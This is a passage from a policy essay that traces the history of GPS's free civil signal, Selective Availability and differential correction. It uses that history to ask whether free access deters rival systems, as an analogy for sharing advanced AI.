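# GPS, its free civil signal and the rival systems built anyway: a test of whether free access deters rival AI programmes

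## How satellite navigation works and how it can be denied

The United States military runs the Global Positioning System (GPS), a satellite navigation system that anyone in the world can use free of charge. Its satellites, normally 24 or more, broadcast radio signals that a receiver uses to work out its position and the exact time. Three other systems cover the whole globe: Russia's GLONASS, the European Union's Galileo and China's BeiDou. All four are global navigation satellite systems (GNSS). Japan and India run smaller systems for their own regions.

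The history of these systems bears on whether other states stop building their own when a leading state gives its system away. This matters to people planning for advanced artificial intelligence (AI) because some of them propose that whoever leads in AI should share the results widely. They hope that rivals who can use the leader's systems will see less reason to race to build their own.

American officials once had a similar hope for GPS. In the 1990s Washington campaigned to make it the world's standard. According to a 2025 account by Brian Weeden, a space policy analyst at the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit adviser to the US government, this was partly because other countries might then see no point in building competing systems and would all rely on one that the US military controlled. Three global rivals now exist, so in the plainest sense the hope failed. It is harder to say why,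 and whether free access prevented anything at all. Much of the answer depends on what the owner of such a system can do to a foreign user, which depends on how the signal works.

### From radio signals to a position

GPS satellites circle the Earth every twelve hours at a height of about 20,200 kilometres. Each broadcasts a fixed code sequence, timed by its atomic clocks, and a slow data message that gives its orbit and current clock error. According to *The Global Positioning System* (Pace, Frost and colleagues, 1995), a study that the research institute RAND made for the White House, five monitoring stations tracked the satellites at the time, a control centre in Colorado calculated their orbits and clock errors, and ground antennas sent the results to the satellites once a day. Every position a receiver calculates therefore depends on data from the operator.

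The receiver generates its own copy of the code and shifts it in time until it lines up with the incoming code. The size of the shift is the signal's travel time, and the travel time multiplied by the speed of light is the distance to the satellite. The trip from a satellite directly overhead takes about 67 milliseconds, according to *GPS Operation*, lecture slides from the Milwaukee School of Engineering. One distance places the receiver somewhere on a sphere around the satellite. A second sphere cuts the first in a circle, and a third cuts that circle at two points, one of which is usually far out in space. Three satellites would therefore be enough if the receiver had a perfect clock.

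A GPS receiver has an inexpensive clock, and small timing errors cause large distance errors. Light travels about 0.3 metres in a nanosecond (a billionth of a second), so a receiver whose clock is a millionth of a second fast gets every distance wrong by 300 metres, and one that is a thousandth of a second fast is off by 300 kilometres. An atomic clock in each receiver would fix this, but according to the Milwaukee slides, one costs more than $10,000. Designers found a cheaper solution that relies on the error being the same for every satellite because, as Scientific American explained, the receiver measures all the signals at the same moment against the same clock.

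Engineers call the raw measurement a pseudorange: the true distance plus the speed of light times the receiver's clock error. For satellite *i* it is

ρᵢ = √[(x − xᵢ)² + (y − yᵢ)² + (z − zᵢ)²] + c·b

Here (xᵢ, yᵢ, zᵢ) is the satellite's position, which the data message supplies; (x, y, z) is the receiver's position; c is the speed of light; and b is the amount by which the receiver's clock runs ahead. The unknowns are x, y, z and b, so the receiver needs four equations, one from each of four satellites. Subtracting one satellite's equation from the other three eliminates c·b and leaves three equations for the three coordinates.

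The calculation gives b as well as the position, so a receiver with a cheap clock can tell the time almost as accurately as the atomic clocks. Telephone networks and financial firms use GPS for this reason, and Weeden thinks timing probably matters more to the economy than navigation does.

The accuracy of a position depends on the error in each pseudorange and the positions of the satellites in the sky. Satellites spread widely apart fix a point better than satellites bunched together. The two effects multiply, so a ranging error of 1.5 metres with a geometry factor of 2 gives a position error of 3 metres. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Global Positioning System Standard Positioning Service Performance Standard* (2020), the official commitment to civil users, reported that good receivers were achieving 3 metres horizontally and 5 metres vertically, 95 per cent of the time. Satellite geometry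 also multiplies errors that the operator introduces deliberately. If the operator falsifies a satellite's clock by 100 nanoseconds, every receiver in view of that satellite gets a distance that is 30 metres out.

### A civil and a military signal

GPS satellites broadcast a civil signal that any receiver can use and military signals that only receivers with the right keys can use. The original civil code is 1,023 bits long and repeats every millisecond, so a receiver finds it quickly. The original military code is some six trillion bits long, repeats once a week, and is much harder to find without already knowing the time. It also occupies ten times the bandwidth, which by Pace and colleagues' figures makes it ten times as resistant to jamming (drowning a signal in radio noise). The US military officially began encrypting this code in January 1994. Encryption shuts out users without keys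 and protects against spoofing, in which an enemy broadcasts imitation signals to mislead receivers.

American and allied forces hold the keys to the encrypted military signal. Their advantage in accuracy has shrunk, and as early as 2009 an official *Frequently Asked Questions* page predicted that it would disappear. Their remaining advantage is a sturdier signal that still works when someone disrupts the civil one.

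Both signals travel only from the satellites to the receivers. The US government's current *Frequently Asked Questions About GPS* page compares the satellites to lighthouses and explains that the government cannot use them to find a lost telephone. Pace and colleagues had already called GPS a "super-lighthouse" and pointed out that an additional user added nothing to the cost of maintaining it, which was about $400 million a year in the mid-1990s. The Department of Defense therefore describes the service as open to an unlimited number of users.

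The operator of a one-way navigation signal has no contact with its users, which makes them hard to bill. It cannot sell advertising as a radio station can, or simply cut off a customer who does not pay, as a telephone company can. Pace and colleagues considered alternatives including taxes on receivers, prepaid cards and paid decryption keys. Charging each user would have meant encrypting the civil signal, and by 1995 too many people owned receivers that could not decrypt it. A private operator would also have had to ask governments to ban GLONASS receivers, because users could switch from a paid GPS to GLONASS as long as Russia gave it away.

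According to Pace and colleagues, GPS has only one of the two features of a public good such as national defence. One person's use takes nothing from another's, but people can be shut out, because the United States could have encrypted every signal from the start. It chose to allow free access, and the spread of cheap receivers later made that choice very hard to reverse.

Pace and colleagues compared GPS to the American interstate highways, which planners justified partly on military grounds. The highways' benefits came from driving on them, and there was little new road-building technology to export. Foreign users of GPS likewise benefit from using a running system. The US government publishes the information manufacturers need to build receivers, so a country that relies on GPS can develop a strong receiver industry without learning how to build or operate the satellites.

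### What the owner can take away

Denial is any act by a system's owner that stops or degrades someone's use of the system. The owner of GPS can do this in four ways, which differ in reach and in how much they harm the owner.

| Means of denial | Reach | Who is hurt | Harm to the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degrade the civil signal from the satellites | Worldwide | Every civil user, friendly or hostile, who has no way to correct the error | Its own civil users lose accuracy; forces with keys do not |
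| Jam the civil signal | One region | Everyone within range, including neutral neighbours and passing aircraft | Its own receivers in the area, if they depend on the civil signal |
| Encrypt the civil signal | Worldwide | Everyone without a key, and everyone whose receiver cannot decrypt | Its own economy and receiver makers, until users replace their equipment |
| Switch the system off | Worldwide | All users | Its own armed forces as well as its economy |

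Three of the four reach the whole world because a satellite 20,200 kilometres up is in view of more than a third of the Earth's surface at once. Pace and colleagues considered the idea of altering the signal above one country to cast a "shadow" over it, and noted that the shadow would fall on its neighbours too.

The United States degraded the civil signal until May 2000, a practice called Selective Availability. On its page *Selective Availability*, the government confirms that it could not confine the effect to a region. An adversary, like anyone else, can also correct the error using a method called differential correction. A receiver at a known position measures the signal's error and broadcasts it, and nearby receivers subtract it. This works because a false satellite clock produces almost the same error for every receiver in the area. Pace and colleagues gave an accuracy of 1 to 5 metres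 for the simplest version, within 100 to 200 kilometres of the known position. Degrading the signal therefore hurts casual users more than a prepared enemy.

American policy now prefers to deny GPS by jamming. The signal is very faint by the time it reaches the ground, so a nearby transmitter can drown it out. RCR Wireless reported at the planning stage that the Bush administration intended to combine jamming and encryption to deny GPS over an area about the size of a typical US county. In 2003 the government claimed that it could already stop hostile use in a war zone without disturbing civilians outside it. Recent wars suggest that interference is harder to confine than that, though other countries did much of the jamming. Weeden cites a 2024 report by OpsGroup, an association of people who work in international flight operations, which counted more than 1,500 affected flights a day, mostly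 around the Middle East, the Black Sea and Russia.

Jamming can also harm the system's owner. In 1995 most military receivers locked on to the civil signal first and used it to find the military one, so an American jammer could have stopped American receivers from starting up. Pace and colleagues urged the Pentagon to end this dependence and to develop jammers against GLONASS. A state with its own satellites no longer has to fear what Washington does to the GPS satellites, but a jammer on the battlefield can still block its signals. Civil signals offer the least protection, because GPS and its rivals put them on the same or similar frequencies so that one receiver can combine them. Weeden points out that one jammer can therefore block them all at once. An independent system helps against jamming mainly if it includes a robust military signal.

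Encrypting the civil signal would let its owner choose who can use it, which none of the other methods of denial allows. Pace and colleagues thought this would be too disruptive to be practical, and they listed encryption and user fees among the changes that could lead to competing systems.

The US government says it has never switched GPS off since declaring the system operational in 1995, and that the millions of people who record the signal would have noticed. It also has strong reasons to leave it on. The White House's *Memorandum on Space Policy Directive 7* (2021), which sets current policy, warns that a long outage could cause severe economic losses and put lives at risk. A study that Weeden cites roughly estimated the benefits of GPS to the US economy at more than $1.4 trillion up to 2017. A threat to turn the whole system off in peacetime would therefore not be very believable.

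Foreign defence ministries have to plan for wartime, and the American position on wartime has been consistent. In the 1992 Federal Radionavigation Plan, the government reserved the right to degrade the civil signal in a national emergency if the president directed it. Six days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the government repeated that it did not intend to use Selective Availability, its deliberate degradation of the civil signal, again. The same notice added that GPS remained responsive to the country's top military command, so an ally could find it either reassuring or worrying.

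### Free access and shared control

Free access means using a system without charge and without a say in how it is run. Shared control means having a formal part in decisions about how the system is designed, operated and denied to users. GPS has offered the world free access for decades but has never offered shared control. The 2021 directive commits the US government to worldwide service free of direct fees, and also to better ways of denying GPS to hostile users. The deputy secretaries of defence and transportation chair the committee that guides the system, and all its members come from US departments and agencies. Outside experts advise the committee, but no foreign government has a vote.

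By 1995 the United States had told the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations body for air travel, that it intended to provide the civil GPS signal without direct charges for ten years and would give six years' notice before ending the service. Such promises can make free access more dependable, because aviation authorities can plan around them, but they don't give those authorities the power to stop the United States from breaking them.

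Pace and colleagues advised against handing GPS to an international body. They argued that the United Nations could not afford the running costs and that the United States would probably go on paying much of the bill. Their most serious objection was that an international operator might not follow American procedures in a war, when American forces depended on the system more than any likely enemy did. But they also wrote that other nations had legitimate reasons to hesitate, "as would the United States if positions were reversed". As a compromise, they proposed agreements with individual allies and differential correction networks that other states would run themselves. The networks would give those states some control over accuracy on their own territory, but no fallback if the GPS signal disappeared, because they only correct that signal.

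A state might build a rival to a free system for two quite different reasons. It may want something better or cheaper than what it has, in which case a good free signal should satisfy it and rivals should appear only when the service gets worse. Pace and colleagues expected competitors if the United States let the satellites decay, introduced fees or encrypted the civil signal. The state may instead object to depending on another government's decisions. A better free signal does not help with that, and may even hurt, since more of the state's economy and armed forces come to depend on it. Pace and colleagues saw this motive too, and thought that other countries hesitated to rely on GPS because its operator could deny it.

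Rivals may build their own systems because the free service is poor or because they want control. If poor service is the reason, their programmes should falter after improvements such as the one in May 2000, when the United States stopped degrading the civil signal. If control is the reason, the improvement should make little difference, and they should ask for a share in decisions when they negotiate. A state can have both motives, along with others such as wanting its own space industry, which makes the record messier than either prediction.

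## 1973 to 1989: civil access and the promise made after KAL 007

Whether the free signal discouraged other states from building their own systems depends partly on when Washington offered it and on what terms. The Pentagon had planned for civil users since 1973, but the earliest explicit promise of free service appears to date from 1991. Popular histories usually date the offer to September 1983, when President Ronald Reagan responded after the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner.

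### Civil use in the original design

In the early 1970s the US Navy and the US Air Force each had a satellite navigation project. In a memo of 17 April 1973, William Clements, the deputy secretary of defence, ordered them to combine their work in a joint office led by the Air Force. Richard Easton quotes the memo in *The origin of civilian uses of GPS*, published in The Space Review. Clements told the office to invite government agencies outside the Defense Department to take part in planning, equipment design and testing, and wrote that "civil user needs should be considered in the design of space-borne equipment". This did not commit the office to meeting civil needs, but it applied to the satellites, which engineers cannot rebuild once they are in orbit.

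Fifteen months later, the NAVSTAR GPS Joint Program Office's *NAVSTAR Global Positioning System Program Management Plan* (1974) described separate military and civil signals (NAVSTAR was the programme's early name). The civil signal would help military receivers find the military one and provide navigation "in the clear to both the military and civil user".

Civil users were a small part of the plan. The NAVSTAR GPS Joint Program Office scheduled first-phase demonstrations that included bombing, aerial refuelling, landing approaches, and operations at sea and on land. Even the cheapest of its three planned receivers, which used only the clear signal, was meant to equip the largest group of users within the Defense Department. American forces therefore had their own reasons to keep the clear signal running.

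Gregory McLaughlin, a naval officer, argues in his staff college paper *The Commercialization of the Global Positioning System* (1997) that the existence of two codes shows that the Defense Department always meant to give civilians access on its own terms. That inference is a little hasty, since the clear code also had a military purpose. The explicit mention of civil users in 1974 is better evidence.

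His comparison with Transit, the first satellite navigation system, is more persuasive. The Navy had built Transit mainly to give missile submarines an accurate position before launch, and its designers coded the signals to keep outsiders from using them. Civilian pressure led to the release of the codes in 1967. By 1983 Transit had nearly 39,000 users, of whom about 800 were military. After Transit, the GPS designers could expect civilian demand, and with two signals the military could meet it with one and keep the better one for itself.

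Congress became interested because it hoped to save money. By McLaughlin's account, a 1978 study by the General Accounting Office (GAO), the congressional audit agency, concluded that GPS could replace many existing navigation systems at a substantial saving. Later that year Congress passed a law directing the president to study all the government's radio navigation systems and find ways to reduce the overlap. The resulting Federal Radionavigation Plan, which the defence and transportation secretaries signed in January 1981, scheduled a preliminary decision on the future mix of systems for 1983 and a final one for 1986. In the passages that Easton and McLaughlin quote, neither Clements nor Congress presented civil access as a way to discourage foreign systems.

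By then, government officials were arguing about how good the civil signal would be, no longer about whether there would be one. According to GAO's *Should NAVSTAR Be Used for Civil Navigation?* (1979), people widely assumed until mid-1978 that the Defense Department would always permit "free access" by civil users. "Free" here almost certainly means unrestricted, since the sentence is about permission, not price. GAO wanted the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American civil aviation, to tell the Pentagon how much accuracy it needed for every stage of flight, not just for cruising between airports. It also worried about the price of receivers, because the owners of some 180,000 private and business aircraft would have to buy them. GAO thought the FAA's price estimate was too high because it left out the sailors and land users who would enlarge the market.

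The Defense Department announced the accuracy it planned for civil users on 7 April 1981 in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette. McLaughlin, who reproduces the notice, calls it somewhat obscure. Once GPS was operational, the department would give the "worldwide civil/commercial community" the highest accuracy that national security allowed. It expected this to be 200 metres "spherical error probable", the radius of a sphere around the true position that contains half of all fixes. McLaughlin gives 15 to 20 metres for the system at full accuracy, so civil accuracy would be roughly ten times worse. The department would review the figure every year and thought it might improve.

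Civil agencies were meanwhile planning to use the signal. Kalafus, Kraemer and colleagues studied for the Transportation Department whether GPS could meet civil navigation needs, when the government still expected the system to be working by about 1983. NASA paid for *The Application of NAVSTAR Differential GPS to Civil Helicopter Operations* (Beser and Parkinson, 1981), which was completed in June of that year. Bradford Parkinson had run the joint GPS office as an Air Force colonel and had signed the letter distributing the 1974 plan.

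The date when civilians could first buy a receiver is less certain. Easton cites the TI 4100 receiver as proof that civilians used GPS before 1983, and *Richard Debunks GPS Myth on History Rage Podcast*, on the website for his book GPS Declassified, puts non-military receivers on the market at least a year before the airliner was lost. McLaughlin dates the first civil receiver to 1984 and says that it cost $150,000 and took two men to carry. If Easton is right, companies were selling to civilians before the president supposedly allowed it. Even if McLaughlin is right, the evidence from the 1974 plan and the 1981 notice still stands. In either case, early buyers got a part-time service. The 1974 plan had expected the first four satellites to allow at most three hours of testing a day, in selected areas.

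### KAL 007 and the statement of 16 September 1983

On 1 September 1983 Korean Air Lines Flight 007, flying from Anchorage to Seoul, drifted off course into prohibited airspace over Soviet military facilities. Weeden writes that Soviet forces took it for an American spy plane, fired warning shots and then destroyed it with air-to-air missiles. All 246 passengers and 23 crew died.

Fifteen days later the deputy press secretary, Larry Speakes, read reporters a two-paragraph statement from the White House (1983). Most of it was about the Soviet Union. He condemned the Soviet government for asserting a right to shoot down airliners that strayed across its borders, and described the American delegation's work on air safety at the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) in Montreal. Between these two passages, he announced that the president had decided the United States was "prepared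 to make available to civilian aircraft the facilities of its Global Positioning System" when the system became operational in 1988. He added that it would give airliners their position in three dimensions.

As worded, the offer covered only aircraft, leaving out ships, surveyors, lorries and telephone networks. The White House did not specify a price, a level of accuracy or how long airlines could rely on the signal, and it did not promise to warn them before withdrawing it. "Prepared to" expressed willingness but did not instruct any agency to act. The Reagan Library has since filed the statement under the heading "Civilian Airlines to be Equipped with GPS", according to its *Global Positioning System for International Civil Use Post KAL007 Shootdown* (2021). The heading overstates the offer, because nobody had offered to equip any airline.

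Unlike the White House statement, the Defense Department's 1981 notice covered commercial users of every kind and gave a figure for accuracy. But the notice also attached a national security condition and a yearly review, neither of which the White House mentioned. The White House statement also carried the president's authority and reached newspapers around the world.

GPS reached full service years late. The 1974 plan scheduled worldwide service for the mid-1980s, and by 1991 the FAA expected a full constellation in 1993. The government declared the system fully operational in 1995, twelve years after the statement and seven years after the date Speakes had given.

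### What the statement changed

Motherboard's *Dropped Pins* says the loss of the airliner "spurred Ronald Reagan to open" a military system for civilian use. Easton found versions of the same story in a 2010 book by Steven Johnson, in The Atlantic in 2014, on the website War Is Boring in 2017, and in the work of Simon Winchester and Walter Isaacson. The War Is Boring article claimed that GPS had been reserved for the military until then, which the 1974 plan contradicts. The Atlantic article claimed only that Reagan decided to speed up civilian use, which is harder to dismiss.

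Weeden makes the most careful case against the strong version. He writes that, apart from the press release, there is no record of a presidential decision or written order that changed GPS policy. In interviews for his doctoral thesis, former officials from several administrations told him they could not recall any part of the programme that changed because of the statement. He relies on Easton's history for the point about the missing order, so the two critics are not wholly independent of each other.

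The Reagan Library's guide to its files on the subject fits their account, since it lists the press statement and a single National Security Council case file, but no directive. But the guide covers only material open to researchers, and archivists often withhold classified papers. A secret order remains possible, though only if all the officials responsible for GPS had forgotten it. McLaughlin loosely calls the statement a "directive" in his summary, but he concludes in the body of his paper that Reagan was announcing a "done deal" to score a diplomatic point against Moscow.

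*The Global Positioning System (GPS) DOD policy issues*, a conference paper from the following year (1984), still listed civil use and user charges among the programme's major issues, which also suggests that little had been settled.

Weeden does think the statement mattered. It turned a little-known military programme into a symbol of American openness that Washington could contrast with Soviet conduct. It probably sped up existing plans for civil aviation to use GPS, and resolutions in Congress also called for faster civilian use. Any acceleration must have been in the planning, because the satellites arrived late. The statement also pre-empted the official timetable, under which the defence and transportation departments were due to reach only a preliminary view in 1983. Once the president had publicly offered GPS to the world's airlines, deciding against civil use would have been embarrassing.

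The statement's longest-lasting effect was inside the government. Several former officials told Weeden that colleagues repeatedly cited it in later disputes between agencies as the founding goal of civil use. Although nobody had written it as policy, the civil side could point to it when the military side wanted restrictions. *A Shared National Asset* (1995), a National Academies study, records that in 1987, at the Pentagon's request, the Transportation Department set up a Civil GPS Service under the Coast Guard to look after civil users.

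The statement probably did less to protect the programme's budget. In GPS World's *From we don't need it to we can't live without it*, a former congressional staff member recalls that the Air Force tried several times to cancel GPS between 1978 and at least the mid-1980s. He does not mention airliners, but recalls that on one of those occasions he gave the programme's defenders an argument about locating the sources of intercepted signals.

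September 1983 is a poor starting date for testing whether free access deters rivals. The Soviet Union was already building GLONASS, so it was not responding to Reagan's offer. The offer also gave other governments little reason not to build their own systems. A transport ministry deciding in 1984 whether to depend on GPS had a press statement about aircraft and a notice in which the Pentagon promised accuracy of 200 metres, subject to annual review, but no assurance that the service would be free.

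### Whether to charge for the signal

Several pressures pushed Congress towards fees in the early 1980s. The federal deficit was large, and the Congressional Budget Office described a growing interest in making users pay for public services, which had already led to new laws. The financial case for GPS was also uncertain. The Defense Department had told Congress in 1978 that a full system could save the military more than $200 million a year by replacing older equipment, but GAO could not document the claim. GAO's *NAVSTAR Global Positioning System: A Program With Many Uncertainties* (1979) noted that civilians could also use the system, which raised the question of what they should contribute.

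Congress ordered a study of user charges, and the Defense Department sent its report to the armed services and appropriations committees in May 1984. The charges were never introduced. Weeden argues that fees would have undermined the goal of widespread use and might have given other countries a reason to build their own systems. If so, fear of rivals shaped American policy on price. But Weeden is explaining why fees failed over the whole life of the programme, and fear of rivals may have mattered less in 1984, when the main rival was already launching satellites, than in the 1990s. Billing individual users would also have meant encrypting the civil signal.

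The Pentagon had a further reason to want many civilian users, since their purchases could make military receivers cheaper, though it may not have seen this in 1984. In 1975 the Institute for Defense Analysis, a research body that advises the Pentagon, considered the cost of the Defense Department's proposal to buy about 23,000 receivers for the armed forces, at an average of about $25,000 each. The analysts thought the price could fall to about $7,000 if manufacturers used the new microelectronics and spread the fixed costs over nearly 100,000 units. They suggested finding the extra buyers in the ground forces and did not consider civilians.

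Civilian sales supplied much of the volume. In 1993 the department bought 13,999 receivers for just under $1,565 each, and McLaughlin credits a large part of the saving to the civil market. During the build-up to the 1991 Gulf War, it hurriedly bought more than 10,000 commercial receivers because it did not have enough of its own. A subscription charge in the 1980s would have shrunk the market and probably made the army's receivers more expensive.

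### The offer to the International Civil Aviation Organization

The explicit promise came on 5 September 1991 at ICAO's air navigation conference in Montreal. Admiral James Busey, the head of the FAA, offered GPS to civil aviation around the world for at least ten years from 1993. He said the US government would make "no charge of any kind" during that time and that GPS would be accurate to 100 metres (Busey 1991, *Remarks by Admiral James B. Busey*). In a draft he had promised that users would pay no charge. The fuller wording limited the promise to American charges, which presumably left other authorities free to bill airlines for their own services.

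Busey stressed that this would save poorer countries from having to invest heavily in radio beacons and other navigation equipment on the ground. He acknowledged that some people might worry that the United States would suddenly withdraw the signal or start charging high fees, but said Washington was planning nothing of the kind: "If we had anything like that in mind, I wouldn't be here". He also offered a demonstration of off-the-shelf equipment that any country could use to check the signal's accuracy, though the equipment could not correct a faulty signal.

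Busey told delegates that the United States would welcome other countries launching navigation satellites, as the Soviet Union was doing. American and Soviet engineers were already working on a receiver that could use both systems. He called GPS a "first step" and said other systems would certainly replace it. The international community would decide how to build and run the eventual global system, he said, and would have to consider who would pay for it.

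This was an unusually open position, and it is hard to reconcile with the American campaign later in the decade to make GPS the world's standard. But Busey spoke for the aviation regulator, to an audience of aviation officials, while the Defense Department owned the satellites. He also offered other countries a say only in a future system, not in GPS itself.

The United States repeated the offer at ICAO's 29th Assembly. *The Need for Reliable Free GNSS Service* (2003), an ICAO paper that the United States presented jointly with 20 African states, describes both offers as lasting for "the foreseeable future" and says that Russia had made a similar offer for GLONASS. In the mid-1990s President Bill Clinton also wrote to ICAO that his government "remains committed" to providing the signal, according to Aviation Week's *Clinton says U.S. is committed to civil use of GPS*.

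The promises to ICAO were for aviation, and other users still had no guarantee. RAND's *A Policy Direction for the Global Positioning System*, a summary of the study by Pace and colleagues, listed whether to "seek to collect user fees" among the questions still facing the government. In February 1996 the Los Angeles Times' *Military Satellite System Vital to U.S. Economy, Study Says* reported that the governing policy still dated from the Reagan administration, and that users from Japan to Europe were growing reluctant to adopt GPS as their standard and were considering support for competing systems. RAND wanted a formal policy that ruled out fees, partly to forestall those systems.

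The following month, in the White House's *1996 GPS Policy* (1996), Clinton extended the commitment to all peaceful civil, commercial and scientific use, "free of direct user fees". The word "direct" would in principle allow an indirect charge, such as a tax on receivers. Congress then wrote the same phrase into the defence authorisation act for the 1998 fiscal year. The resulting section of the *United States Code* requires the secretary of defence to provide the civil service continuously and worldwide without such fees, and to develop ways of preventing hostile use in a particular area.

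Under President George W. Bush, some defence officials who regarded civil users as "free riders" again raised the idea of charging them, but the administration's 2004 policy restated that GPS would remain free. By then a direct fee would have required Congress to change the law.

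## 1990 to 2007: the degraded civil signal and its removal

In the 1990s the United States promised a free civil signal but did not settle how good it would be. For most of that decade the Pentagon deliberately degraded it, so foreign governments were weighing a free service whose owner openly kept the best accuracy for itself. The United States stopped degrading the signal in May 2000. The officials who recommended the change told President Clinton, among other things, that they hoped it would discourage Europe from building a rival.

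### How the Pentagon degraded the signal

The Pentagon switched on Selective Availability (SA) on 25 March 1990, according to the US government's *GPS and Selective Availability Talking Points*, a briefing paper from 2000. Operators made each satellite's clock signal run slightly ahead or behind in an irregular pattern, a technique called dithering. They could also falsify the orbit details in the data message. The changes followed a code, so authorised military receivers could remove them.

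Everyone else got a position that wandered in random directions, sometimes quickly and sometimes slowly, up to about 100 metres from the truth and occasionally further, according to the trade magazine Aviation Today. Pace and colleagues report that the official horizontal accuracy fell from 20 to 30 metres to 100 metres, 95 per cent of the time. Users could not quickly average out the error because of the way it changed.

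The armed forces first called selective availability (SA) "accuracy denial" and renamed it when civilians began to use GPS in the late 1980s. When SA ended, Leick recalled in *Letter from the Editor*, written for a GPS journal, that experts had debated its usefulness and wisdom since it began.

### How a nearby receiver cancels the error

A simplified example shows the arithmetic of differential correction. A car stands at a marker on an east-west road, with one satellite 25,000 kilometres to the west and another 25,000 kilometres to the east. If the car moves east, the western distance grows and the eastern one shrinks by the same amount, so the receiver finds its distance east of the marker by subtracting the eastern distance from the western one and halving the result. An error in the receiver's clock adds the same amount to both distances, so the subtraction cancels it.

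Suppose the operator falsifies the satellite clocks so that the western distance comes out 60 metres too long and the eastern one 40 metres too short. Half the difference between these errors is 50 metres, so the car appears to be 50 metres east of where it is. A reference station 20 kilometres to the east knows its own position exactly. It measures its distance to both satellites, works out the error in each measurement, and broadcasts the corrections. The station's clock is also off, adding 15 metres to both of its measurements.

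| Distance in metres | Western satellite | Eastern satellite |
|---|---|---|
| Car, true | 25,000,000 | 25,000,000 |
| Car, measured | 25,000,060 | 24,999,960 |
| Station, true | 25,020,000 | 24,980,000 |
| Station, measured | 25,020,075 | 24,979,975 |
| Correction the station broadcasts | −75 | +25 |
| Car, corrected | 24,999,985 | 24,999,985 |

The two corrected distances are equal, so the car is back at the marker. The station's clock error leaves an error of 15 metres in both distances, but this affects only the car's estimate of the time, by 50 nanoseconds. A real receiver does the same with four or more satellites and three coordinates.

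The cancellation is not quite perfect, because a falsified orbit produces slightly different errors in different places. If the operator shifts a satellite's reported position by 100 metres, the errors at two receivers 100 kilometres apart differ by at most about half a metre. Corrections also become less accurate with age. If the false error is changing by half a metre a second, a ten-second-old correction leaves the user's position off by five metres, so stations had to broadcast frequently.

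The station corrects a measurement without identifying the cause of the error, so it removes deliberate errors and most natural ones, such as delays in the upper atmosphere, together. The *Talking Points* put corrected accuracy at 1 to 7 metres, whereas Pace and colleagues gave 22 metres as the official accuracy of the encrypted military signal. A civilian near a station could therefore get a more accurate position than a soldier with keys but no correction.

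Corrections could also travel a long way. In a simulation by Pace and colleagues, just 13 radio beacons of 120 watts each in Northeast Asia covered a large area. Range increased at night, when the upper atmosphere reflects the beacons' signals back to the ground. An army could plausibly use a neutral neighbour's harbour beacons, and in a crisis the United States would find it awkward to jam or bomb equipment that kept civilian ships safe.

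### The Gulf War and the Transportation Department

The Pentagon set the SA error to zero in September 1990, after Iraq invaded Kuwait and less than six months after SA began, and restored it on 1 July 1991. American forces in the war were relying on hurriedly bought commercial receivers, which SA degraded as much as anyone else's. Military receivers were so scarce that, according to Pace and colleagues, the Japanese government bought many of the commercial ones and gave them to the allies, because the Pentagon could not quickly get a waiver from its own purchasing rules.

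Turning SA off would also have improved accuracy for any Iraqi unit with a commercial receiver. The Pentagon had designed SA for this situation, but in the first war after its introduction, the benefit to American soldiers of turning it off outweighed the benefit of denying accuracy to the enemy. The problem was partly temporary, because the Pentagon could leave SA on once all American units had military receivers.

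Civil agencies at home had no such remedy. The Transportation Department wanted airliners to navigate by GPS and considered an error of 100 metres a serious obstacle. The Coast Guard, then part of the department, was setting up correction beacons for ships. For aircraft, the FAA planned the Wide Area Augmentation System (WAAS), which would broadcast corrections across the country from geostationary satellites, which stay above the same point on the equator.

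Weeden sums up the result as one federal agency running a programme to undo another's. The Pentagon saw WAAS and similar projects in Europe as a threat to national security. Taxpayers funded the deliberate error through the defence budget, and the FAA paid for its removal with money from a trust fund that draws on aviation charges such as ticket taxes.

Pace and colleagues reported that Canada, Australia, New Zealand and Japan had expressed interest in taking part in WAAS. Pace and colleagues thought foreign governments saw such systems as a way to protect themselves against changes in American policy without paying for their own satellites. If so, SA was giving other countries a reason to build the first, cheapest part of an independent system.

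### The advice of 1995

The US government commissioned two large studies of GPS. Congress requested the first in the 1994 defence authorisation act. The National Research Council took the technical questions and the National Academy of Public Administration took management and funding (National Academies 1995). They delivered a joint report in May 1995. The second, a RAND study by Pace and colleagues, appeared later that year.

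Congress asked its advisers whether the government could recover some of the cost of GPS from users, whether to privatise all or part of the system, and whether international participation in managing, operating and financing it would be consistent with American interests. By 1995, then, Congress had at least formally raised the question of sharing control.

The National Research Council's committee recommended setting the SA error to zero immediately and adding a second civil frequency, which would allow ordinary receivers to correct for delays in the upper atmosphere. Pace and colleagues wanted the government to keep SA as a military option and not turn it off yet. They recommended that the president and the defence secretary decide later, after consulting other countries and after the armed forces had shown that they could block GPS and its corrections by other means.

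Their caution is a little surprising, because their own analysis found little military benefit in SA. They calculated that GPS guidance could make Scud-type missiles 20 to 25 per cent more accurate, which made no practical difference to such an inaccurate weapon, and that the degraded civil signal supplied most of that gain anyway. Cruise missiles worried them more, but a likely adversary had between a few dozen and a few hundred precision weapons, while the United States had fired 288 Tomahawk cruise missiles in the Gulf War alone.

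Defenders of SA argued for leaving it on in peacetime because it discouraged foreign armed forces from relying on GPS, and because if civilians got used to the better signal, no president would dare to degrade it again, even in a crisis. Pace and colleagues replied that the spread of differential correction was making both arguments obsolete.

They also doubted that SA was doing much economic harm, because falling prices drove the receiver market far more than accuracy did. But many commercial users complained that it forced them to spend billions of dollars a year on correction systems, according to the Los Angeles Times, which also reported that Russia's GLONASS already gave its more accurate signal to everyone.

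Pace and colleagues supported their advice against fees with a rough calculation. A $50 tax on each of the 1.5 million receivers they expected Americans to buy in 2000 would raise $75 million, before subtracting the cost of collection and the sales the tax would prevent. That was less than the price of two satellites and less than a fifth of a year's running costs.

The proposed guarantees were a presidential directive, then agreements with Japan and Europe. Statements of intent in planning documents, or from the FAA to ICAO, would probably not reassure foreign governments enough. The United States could also let other countries monitor signal quality independently and promise not to interfere. It might offer to switch off Selective Availability in peacetime to make an agreement more attractive. But the satellites and their control stations would stay under American jurisdiction.

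### RAND's case that a free signal would forestall rivals

Pace and colleagues also explained why they expected GPS to have few competitors, in the clearest advance statement of the deterrence claim. They noted that GPS had no technical monopoly, since Russia, Europe and Japan had the satellite factories and rockets to build something similar. Russia had done so, but Europe and Japan had chosen to concentrate on receivers and services that used GPS.

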